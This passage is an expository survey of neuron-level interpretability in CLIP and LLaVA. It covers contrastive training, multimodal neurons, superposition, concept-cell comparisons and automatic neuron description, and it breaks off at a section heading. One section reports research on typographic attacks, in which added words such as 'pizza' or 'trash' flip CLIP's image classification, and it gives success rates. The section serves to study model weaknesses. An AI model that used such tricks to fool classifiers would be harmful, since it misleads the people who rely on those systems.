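# Neuron-level analysis of vision-language models

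## Neurons, heads and layers in a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles both images and text. It may, for example, match pictures with captions or answer questions about a photograph. Neuron-level analysis tries to establish which images or words activate the model's smallest computing units, called neurons, and how their activity changes the output. A neuron here is a single number that a layer produces after applying a non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This work began in 2021 with CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, and later moved to chat models that accept pictures. Other researchers explain the same models through larger parts, mainly attention heads and whole layers. How well the two kinds of explanation fit together is an open question.

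### CLIP's training and its use as a classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Both vectors lie in one space, the joint embedding space, where cosine similarity measures how well an image with vector $u$ and a text with vector $v$ match:

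$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors. Dividing by their lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between them, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Training runs in batches. From $N$ image-text pairs the encoders produce all $N\times N$ similarities $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and text $j$. Only $N$ of these belong to true pairs. The loss treats every image as a multiple-choice question whose right answer is its own caption, and every caption as a question whose right answer is its own image:

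$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\lambda s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\lambda s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_{ji}}}\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scale that CLIP also learns (the inverse of the temperature). Lowering this loss raises the similarity of true pairs relative to the mismatched pairs in the same batch, and the training doesn't require category labels for the images.

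To classify a picture, a user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those particular classes. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, with the image at (3, 4), the text for "dog" at (4, 3) and the text for "cat" at (12, 5). These vectors have lengths 5, 5 and 13, respectively. The image's cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 with "dog" and 56/65 ≈ 0.86 with "cat", so the user picks "dog", even though the raw dot product with "cat" is more than twice as large. With $\lambda = 10$, the softmax (the fraction inside the loss) turns these similarities into probabilities of about 73% and 27%. The procedure is the same for real CLIP embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. Because images and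 texts share the space, a researcher can also compare texts with any partial vector in it, such as the contribution of a single component.

### The vision transformer

CLIP's image encoder is either a vision transformer (ViT) or a ResNet. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) give the equations for the ViT in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. The ViT cuts the image into patches, maps each patch linearly to a vector, and adds information about the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. An additional class token starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, and its final state becomes the image representation.

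The tokens then pass through $L$ blocks, each with an attention layer (MSA, for multi-head self-attention) followed by an MLP layer. Neither layer overwrites a token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. With $Z^l$ for all the token vectors after block $l$:

$$\hat{Z}^{l}=Z^{l-1}+\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}),\qquad Z^{l}=\hat{Z}^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

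A projection matrix $P$ finally carries the class token into the joint embedding space. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors that Gandelsman and colleagues treat separately.)

An attention layer moves information between tokens, and it does so through several attention heads, each with its own weights. To the class token, head $h$ adds

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K}\alpha_i^{h}\,W_{VO}^{h}\,z_i$$

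where $z_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $K$ the number of patches. The attention weights $\alpha_i^h$ sum to one and depend on the image; the matrix $W_{VO}^h$ is fixed after training. ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, has 24 blocks with 16 heads each, or 384 heads.

An MLP layer, by contrast, processes each token separately, and it is here that the transformer's neurons sit. A neuron takes the dot product of the token's vector with a fixed set of input weights and passes the result through GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, write the contribution of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ to token $i$ as activation times output weight vector. With $a$ for the activation:

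$$e_i^{l,n}=a_i^{l,n}\,w^{l,n}$$

If $w$ is (2, −1) and the activation is 3, the neuron adds (6, −3) to the token; at an activation of zero it adds nothing. The image determines how much the neuron adds, but always along the same line. A head's output can point in many directions, depending on the tokens it combines. A neuron is therefore simpler to describe than a head, but there are far more neurons than heads.

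### The ResNet

A ResNet is a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid with one number per location, and each channel is a neuron. An ordinary ResNet ends by averaging each channel over all locations. CLIP's version replaces this averaging with an attention-pooling layer, which Bu and Gandelsman (2025) describe in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. The last convolutional block yields $C$ channels on a grid of $K$ locations. Each location becomes a token with $C$ coordinates, one per neuron. The class token is the mean of these tokens rather than a learned vector. The model then adds position information and combines the tokens with a single multi-head attention layer, whose output at the class token is the image embedding.

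Every last-layer neuron therefore reaches the output through one set of heads, which makes its path short and easy to write down. Paths from earlier layers are harder to write down. Like the vision transformer, the ResNet has residual connections, but it applies a ReLU after each addition, and a ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. For example, ReLU(5 − 3) is 2, whereas ReLU(5) + ReLU(−3) is 5. A researcher can therefore split the vision transformer's output into one term per layer, but can do this for the ResNet only within its last stage.

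### Language models that take images as input

CLIP can rank captions but cannot write one. LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, joins an image encoder to a language model, a network that extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The encoder is CLIP's ViT-L/14 and the language model is Vicuna, an open model for conversation. Between them stands a projection matrix $W$, which turns the encoder's patch vectors $Z_v$ into vectors of the same length as Vicuna's word embeddings:

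$$H_v = W\,Z_v$$

Vicuna receives these visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence and generates the answer. Other models use more elaborate connectors, but many also consist of an encoder, a connector and a language model.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they adjusted only $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, and kept both large networks frozen. In the second, they adjusted $W$ and Vicuna together. For the chatbot version, this stage used 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises that a text-only model had generated from captions and object positions. The image encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so its neurons have the same weights in LLaVA as in CLIP. But LLaVA uses the patch vectors, while CLIP's own classification depends on the final class token, so a neuron that matters little for one may still matter for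 the other.

Neurons sit in the MLP layers of the encoder and the language model. The original connector has none because it is purely linear. LLaVA-1.5, a later version, replaces it with a two-layer MLP (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), whose hidden units are also neurons. Most of the neurons belong to the language model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the language model has 32 blocks with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total (Xu, Lan and colleagues, *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, 2025).

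### Ablation, direct effect and indirect effect

A neuron can be active without the output depending on it. The usual test for dependence is to remove a component and measure the change in, for instance, zero-shot accuracy. Setting the component to zero is crude because many components add roughly the same vector for every image, and the rest of the network has adapted to that vector. Mean ablation instead replaces the component's value with its average over a dataset, which keeps the constant part and removes only the variation between images.

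A component's direct effect, or first-order effect, is what it adds to the output through the residual stream alone. For a neuron in the vision transformer, this is $P e_0^{l,n}$, its contribution to the class token (token 0) after projection. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the class token and an average of 1 over the dataset, and its projected output vector has a dot product of 0.02 with the text embedding for "dog". The neuron directly adds 0.06 to the dot product between image and text, and mean ablation of the direct effect reduces this contribution to 0.02. The calculation leaves out the neuron's activations on the image patches, because they can influence CLIP's output only if a later attention head carries them to the class token.

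A neuron's indirect effect is its total effect on the output through every route. To measure it, a researcher alters the neuron, recomputes everything after it and records the change in the output. In their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues alter the neuron by replacing its activation on each token with a mean for that token. The name is a little confusing because the total includes the direct effect, and because the same three researchers had used the phrase in 2023 for the influence of one layer on later layers only.

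The total effect of ablating a neuron is also an imperfect measure of what the neuron does. Many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so removing one may barely change the output. Networks also self-repair, meaning that later components change their outputs after an ablation in ways that partly restore what was lost. A small change in the output is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does nothing. Gandelsman and colleagues proposed a measure between the direct and total effects, called the second-order effect, which counts what a neuron contributes through later attention heads while the attention weights stay fixed.

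The direct effects of all heads and all neurons are terms of one sum, but a late head's direct effect depends on earlier neurons because the head multiplies token vectors that already contain their contributions. An MLP neuron can therefore compute a concept that appears several layers later as the direct effect of a head. Ranking components by direct effect then attributes the concept entirely to the head.

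### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neuron-level analysis is complicated by polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Some neurons stand for a single concept, but many are polysemantic. Gandelsman and colleagues give ships and cars as an example from CLIP. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that cleanly interpretable neurons are fairly common in some image classifiers but seem rare in large language models, and offers a theory of why.

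There is a theoretical reason to expect individual neurons to mean something: an MLP layer applies its non-linearity to each hidden unit separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual units. In the residual stream, no single coordinate is special, because one could rotate all the vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing the model's behavior. The non-linearity rules out such a rotation in the MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues call a basis with this property privileged, and they use the word "neuron" only for the coordinates of a privileged basis.

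A layer in superposition represents more features (properties of the input, such as "dog snout" or "red") than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for just $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they rarely interfere, and the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference.

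Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so an active feature interferes with its two neighbours, causing a false reading of about 0.31 on each. Its dot product with the other two features is about −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. If the two dimensions were neurons, each would take a non-zero value for at least four of the five features.

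The researchers themselves thought it very unclear how far such results generalise to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two as related but distinct, and *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. Whatever the cause, a label for a neuron may name only one of the things it responds to, and a concept may have no neuron of its own. Some researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many of the features found in activation space are substantially less polysemantic than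 neurons.

### Three meanings of "multimodal neuron"

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "multimodal neuron" to this field in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, applying it to neurons in CLIP's image encoder. Their best-known example is the "Spider-Man" neuron, which, as The Decoder reported, responds to photographs of spiders, to an image of the word "spider" and to drawings. The image encoder receives no text tokens, so the written word reaches this neuron as pixels. The inspiration came from neuroscience. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues of a neuron in the human brain that fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry, for drawings of her and for her written name.

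Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, used "multimodal" differently, for neurons in a language model that respond to image content and promote the matching word in the caption. They studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and used a linear layer to connect it to an image encoder trained without any text. Unit 2019 in layer 14, for example, is active on horses, and its output vector promotes words such as "horses" and "ponies".

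Xu and colleagues defined multimodal neurons by activity alone. In LLaVA-1.5, they looked for neurons with high activations on both image tokens and text tokens, such as one that is active on the patches that show doughnuts and on the pieces of the word "doughnuts" in the accompanying description. A neuron could meet this criterion and still promote unrelated words in the output. A neuron that promotes the word "horses" in response to pictures of horses could also fail the criterion, by being inactive when the word itself appears in the prompt. CLIP's image encoder has no text tokens, so it cannot contain multimodal neurons of this kind. Counting them in LLaVA therefore does not measure how common Spider-Man neurons are.

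## 2021: Neurons for people, places and emotions in CLIP

Goh and colleagues published their study in the online journal *Distill* in March 2021, two months after the announcement of CLIP. They found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined and focused on a mid-sized one called RN50x4. According to OpenAI, this is a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scaled up fourfold. The neurons they studied are the roughly 2,560 channels of its last convolutional layer. Only attention pooling separates this layer from the image embedding, so it is a natural place to look for abstract concepts. The choice limits the findings, because they don't cover earlier layers and CLIP's vision transformers have no final convolutional layer.

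### Three kinds of evidence about a neuron

For each neuron, the researchers looked at its dataset examples, the images from a large collection that activate it most. They also used feature visualization, in which an optimiser adjusts the pixels of an artificial image step by step to increase the neuron's activation. They also made images of English words and recorded which words activated the neuron most.

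These methods fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one result. Photographs that activate a neuron may share a background as well as a subject. An optimised image has no accidental background, but it may not resemble any image the model receives in use. The word test covers only things that people can write down.

The Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in the layer, responds to spiders, the written word "spider", the hero in costume, Peter Parker (his civilian identity), and other heroes and villains from the films and comics. For contrast, Goh and colleagues show a person-detecting neuron from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. That neuron responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

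### Faceted feature visualization

A neuron that responds to photographs, drawings and words is hard to visualize because the optimizer tends to mix them into one senseless picture or to produce only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme such as faces, logos, text or architecture.

They first collect images with the theme and train a linear classifier to tell them from ordinary images, using the activations of a lower layer. Let $g$ be the network up to that layer, $f$ the part from there to the neuron, and $w$ the classifier's weights. The optimiser then looks for an image $x$ that maximises

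$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, the gradient $\nabla f$ measures how strongly each lower-layer value affects the neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the term rewards signs of the theme only where they also affect the neuron. Suppose the lower layer had just two values, with $g(x) = (2, 3)$, a gradient of (1, 0) and $w = (0.5, 4)$. Without the gradient, the term would be $w^T g(x) = 13$, of which 12 comes from a value that doesn't affect the neuron. Multiplying by the gradient reduces the term to 1. The researchers also tried leaving out the gradient and got much worse images.

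With the face theme, emotion neurons produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces. The method pushes every image towards a face, so a face is weak evidence about the neuron, and the expression is more informative. The researchers also had difficulty getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, and were unsure why.

### Images sorted by activation level

The images that activate a neuron most show only its peak response, and most images activate it far less. Goh and colleagues therefore divided the neuron's range of activations, from strongest inhibition to strongest excitation, into equal steps and sampled the same number of images from each. They had to run millions of images through the model to fill the extreme steps. A labeller then sorted the sampled images into categories without seeing the activations, though the team had drawn on its hypothesis about the neuron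 to choose those categories. One co-author, Nick Cammarata, labelled more than 1,500 images. The researchers then plotted the share of each category at each step.

The most detailed example is the Donald Trump neuron. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images and measured activations in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump, including caricatures and campaign hats. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly.

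At the other end, images about black and gay rights gave negative values. The sample contained only four such images, so the researchers took ten more for each topic from an image search, without looking at the activations first. These gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. The values were measured before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the later parts of CLIP receive the same signal from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other image that doesn't activate it.

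These plots measure precision, the share of strongly activating images that show Trump, but not recall, the share of Trump images that activate the neuron strongly. So many images have activations near zero that any pictures of Trump among them would hardly be visible in the plot. For this neuron, the researchers therefore also searched for photographs of particular people giving speeches and measured the activations.

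Another neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and its highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols of what the researchers call East Africa. The plot showed that at medium activations, which are much more common, the images were mostly related to ethnicity, which a label based on the top images alone would have left out.

### Neuron families and the share that people can interpret

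Goh and colleagues sorted neurons from four CLIP models into families by hand, after viewing hundreds of images for each neuron. Besides people, regions and emotions, the families include religions, art styles, holidays, brands, fictional universes, colours and periods of time. The emotion neurons respond to body language and words as well as faces. The surprise neuron, for example, responds to "OMG!" and to mostly hidden faces. Some neurons are less abstract, such as a typographic neuron that responds to a string more strongly the closer its spelling is to "-ing".

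A region neuron responds to the names of countries and cities in its region, to the region's architecture, clothing, wildlife and public figures, and to faces of its most common ethnicity. Many also respond to their region on a world map, even when the map has no labels. The regions range in size from the Northern Hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom. In those models, a neuron for Europe seemed to respond to British content instead.

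The researchers estimated the number of region neurons by comparing the five words that activated each neuron most with a list of places, nationalities and currencies. All five were on the list for 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer. This count is too low because region neurons may also respond to words that aren't on the list, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. The researchers therefore grouped the neurons by how many of their five words were geographical and estimated what share of each group was regional. They estimated a total of about 4% of the layer under a fairly conservative definition and perhaps 8% under a liberal one, or roughly 100 to 200 neurons. The definitions differ in how they treat polysemantic neurons and those with a weak secondary link to a place, such as an entrepreneurship neuron that is active for California.

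The claim that most neurons in the layer are interpretable rests on a sample of 50. The researchers judged 38 of these (76%) interpretable, 9 (18%) polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and 3 (6%) as yet uninterpretable. Their 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%. Three cases out of 50 are compatible with an uninterpretable share of anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

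These intervals account only for sampling error. The bigger weakness is that the researchers judged the neurons themselves and report no independent raters, so the 76% is best read as the impression of people who knew the model well. Someone who looks at enough images will often find a theme, and the study didn't systematically test whether the labels predict responses to new images. Later researchers ran such tests with human participants.

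Many of the polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated concepts whose written names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called a neuron "conjoined" when its concepts overlap superficially in one form, here spelling, and it responds to everything associated with each of them. By contrast, they found no shared feature to explain why a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cars and the heads of cats. They suggested that conjoined neurons might be left over from early training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, or might be an efficient way to pack concepts, as the theory of superposition would suggest. They could not rule out coincidence, since a neuron with so many forms of input has many chances for an accidental overlap.

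Some concepts seemed to have no neuron of their own. CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron, nor any simple combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated structure. Most people CLIP can identify also lack their own neuron. For example, CLIP represents Pence partly with the Trump neuron.

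### How neurons combine into classes and emotions

To see how neurons work together, Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier scores each class by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. It was sparse, meaning that most weights were zero, and it used an average of only three neurons per class. The correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones for 56.4% of images, which was poor by the standards of 2021 but well above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

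The classifier has so few weights that a person can read all of them. A bird neuron supports the classes bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and a neuron for string instruments supports violin and banjo. ImageNet's classes come from a similar hierarchy, but CLIP was never trained on it, and the researchers suggested that such hierarchies may be a universal feature of learning systems. A simpler explanation is that captions contain words like "bird" and "dog". The experiment shows that a few neurons carry enough information to separate many classes. It doesn't show that CLIP itself relies on those neurons when it compares an image with a text, a limit that applies to any trained classifier.

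For that comparison, the researchers needed the path from the neurons to the output. The attention pooling complicates this path because its weights depend on the image. If one ignores the spatial structure, the similarity between image and text takes a simple form:

$$\mathrm{logit}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{|x_{\text{img}}|\,|x_{\text{text}}|}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ contains the neurons' activations, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For any sentence, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives one weight per neuron, so the text encoder in effect produces a linear classifier. The researchers called the approximation somewhat extreme. The approximation merges all the attention heads into one matrix, whereas Bu and Gandelsman later treated each head separately.

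They used the formula to find out how CLIP can distinguish more emotions than it has emotion neurons. For each word on a list of emotions, they computed the neuron weights for three prompts, such as "i am feeling {emotion}". Sparse logistic regression then picked out the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others, and the researchers removed by hand those that respond to bigrams (adjacent pairs of letters or words). The results read like equations:

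- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- surprised = celebration + shock

Because these sums come from a regression, they contain the neurons that distinguish an emotion from the others on the list, not every neuron that contributes to it. The labels also oversimplify the sums, since each word stands for a neuron that responds to many things.

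To check the approximation, the researchers ran the model on a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum and confirmed that the score of the emotion word rose. This causal test partly supports the approximation, since it shows that the top neuron pushes the output in the predicted direction. The researchers did not test the other neurons in the sum or remove a neuron to see whether CLIP needs it for real photographs.

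### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to a concept both as an object and as a written word, then the word alone may change how CLIP classifies an image. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP and first observed that it was learning to read, proposed testing this by putting misleading text on images. The researchers called this a typographic attack. Handwritten paper labels on everyday objects often changed the classification.

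To measure how often these attacks work, Goh and colleagues added a word to ImageNet photographs at eight fixed positions, in a consistent font. The model classified one picture of a chihuahua correctly with a probability of 17.5%, but after they added the word "pizza", it classified the picture as a pizza with a probability of 83.7%. They tested each attack on 1,000 images and counted a success if the target class ranked first only after the text was added. The linear classifier, trained on CLIP's activations, was right for 74.2% of the images before the attacks.

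| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article's text gives a success rate of 97% for the most successful attacks, slightly above the rate for "trash" in its table. These rates are not typical of arbitrary words, because the researchers searched for words that work. They found "shark" by trying short class names and the other three by inspecting neurons. One neuron, for example, responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". OpenAI described the piggy bank attack as forcing a finance neuron, number 1330, to fire.

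The successful attacks confirm a prediction made by examining neurons, while most labels in the study have no such confirmation. But the success rates of the three attacks found this way range from 36% to 95%, so knowing that a neuron responds to both the word and the object is not enough to predict how well an attack will work. The researchers also changed the image, not the neuron. The added text alters many activations at once, so showing that the finance neuron is responsible would require suppressing it and checking whether the attack fails. Later research on CLIP's vision transformers traced part of the response to written words to particular attention heads.

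The researchers also compared CLIP with people on the Stroop task, which involves naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The mismatch makes people slower and causes them to make more errors. CLIP cannot take extra time, and its error rate was very high.

### Biased associations

The same breadth of response produces associations that would be harmful in use. OpenAI listed a "Middle East" neuron (1895) linked to terrorism, an "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America, and a neuron (1257) that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Some emotion sums contain similar links. The sum for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, and the sum for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people.

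One of these associations also appears in the activations of the whole layer. Goh and colleagues drew words as images, recorded the layer's activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. The cosine similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was then 0.52, the highest they observed for any word that does not contain "terror". The subtraction is necessary because all the images look alike, with black text on a white background. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to more than 0.99.

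The study examined what CLIP's neurons respond to, but did not measure how often these associations lead to harmful classifications. The researchers noted that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a model prejudiced. For instance, a neuron for hate speech might help match hateful images with captions that refute them. The researchers regarded such neurons as warning signs that can point to biases nobody had thought to look for.

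### The comparison with concept cells in the human brain

The Halle Berry neuron that inspired the work on CLIP was a rare find. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. They recorded 993 units, each either a single neuron or the combined signal of several neighbouring ones. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. They also tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Only eight units, including the Halle Berry neuron, responded to both an individual and the matching name.

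Such neurons therefore made up less than 1% of the recorded units, but this figure isn't comparable to the 76% of CLIP neurons that seemed interpretable, because a patient saw about 90 pictures in a session, whereas researchers could search millions of images for ones that activate a CLIP neuron. Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly did not claim that a neuron codes for only one thing. Some units responded to two different people, and if each neuron responded to just one thing, they would have been very lucky to find an activating picture within half an hour.

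Neuroscientists later called such cells "concept cells", but Goh and colleagues avoided the term for CLIP because it might lead people to read too much into artificial neurons. They preferred to think of the CLIP neurons as a visual version of the topic features in language models, which are active for a range of related words. They also quoted Quian Quiroga on the transformation of visual shapes into conceptual information, but left out his reference to memory because they considered it less relevant to their subject.

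*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), describes concept cells as building blocks for memories of personal experiences. One neuron responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this as a sign that the link came from the patient's own experience and not from a category such as "the cast of *Friends*". A patient's neuron can also acquire a new association within hours. CLIP has no neuron for Aniston, but its *Friends* neuron is active for her. CLIP's associations come instead from captions that millions of people wrote, and its weights are fixed after training.

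Some human neurons also respond across the senses. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 follow-up by Quian Quiroga's group, in which one neuron responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. CLIP's image encoder, by contrast, receives only pixels.

Some neuroscientists doubt that the human cells represent concepts. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* reports recordings from 1,204 neurons in 15 patients who viewed 500 photographs of objects. The researchers used a deep network to place the photographs in a space of visual features, and found neurons that respond to objects within one region of that space. On this account, a neuron could respond to two people because they look similar. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a comparable account of responses to faces. They object that the study behind it showed each picture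 only once and used a weak criterion for a response, and that the neurons responded too late for visual perception. If the feature account is right, the human neurons may resemble CLIP's more closely in some ways, but they would be a poorer model of abstraction.

Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*. One of them, Leila Reddy, had also worked on the 2005 study. They used brain scans of five people who had viewed 50 test images. For each pair of images, they calculated how different the responses were in the hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, and how different they were in a neural network. They then correlated the two sets of differences. As a group, CLIP and other multimodal networks matched the hippocampus significantly better than purely visual networks or language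 models did. The difference between CLIP alone and an ordinary ResNet was not significant.

The result is suggestive at most. The participants' responses did not agree across the whole hippocampus, so the researchers used only the 30 voxels (small cubes of the scan) with the strongest responses. Each voxel also contains many neurons, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring neurons in this region typically respond to unrelated things, which makes concept cells invisible in such scans. A match at this level could therefore come from some other property of multimodal networks.

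In *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through FMRI-Based Neural Encoding*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with the brain at what they call the neuron level, using scans of 184 people watching film clips. They used activity patterns in CLIP to predict activity in brain networks for vision, language and attention. However, their "neurons" are single dimensions of the query and key vectors from which attention heads compute their weights, not units after a non-linearity, so the results aren't evidence about the channels that Goh and colleagues described.

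## 2022 to 2025: Automatic neuron descriptions and tests of their accuracy

Goh and colleagues looked at hundreds of images for each CLIP neuron they sorted, which is possible for one layer but not for every neuron in a large model. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, estimated that testing how well people understand the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the neurons in LLaVA-1.5's language model would cost more than a million dollars.

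Attempts to describe neurons automatically began before CLIP. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, compares the image regions where a neuron is active with regions people labelled by hand, and gives the neuron the best-matching label. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that the method requires images with a label on every pixel and cannot find a concept that is missing from the labels.

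### MILAN: captions for the regions that activate a neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons). MILAN writes a free-form description of each neuron instead of choosing one from a fixed list. It represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. Its training data covered about 20,000 units from seven vision networks, none of them CLIP. For each unit, three people described what the marked regions had in common.

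The researchers then trained two models on these 60,000 descriptions. One estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the set of regions $E$ with the words $d$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all. For a new neuron, MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions that are probable given the regions and picks the one with the highest value of

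$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),\qquad \lambda=0.2$$

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that fit almost anything. Suppose a person would describe the regions as "animals" with a probability of 0.10 and "dog faces" with a probability of 0.06, but would use "animals" for 5% of all neurons and "dog faces" for only 0.1%. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "dog faces" −1.43, so MILAN picks "dog faces".

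On four networks left out of its training data, MILAN produced descriptions that resembled the human ones more than Network Dissection's labels did. On BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25. Some of MILAN's descriptions were wrong or incomplete. It described one neuron as "noodle dishes", but according to a human annotator, that neuron responds to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. Its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes omitted the cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) add that MILAN's dependence on its human-labelled dataset limits its use on other tasks.

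Hernandez and colleagues also used MILAN's descriptions to edit a network. They trained a small classifier on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. The classifier's accuracy was 69.9% on test images without misleading text and 58.8% on test images with a randomly chosen class name in the corner. MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, or by 3.1 points when the researchers did not use such images to decide how many units to delete. Deleting units chosen in the same way but without regard to their descriptions raised accuracy by less than one point. The study of typographic attacks on CLIP had not included such a test. However, the researchers had trained this classifier to rely on text,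 and deleting the units recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

### CLIP-Dissect: comparing activations with CLIP's similarities

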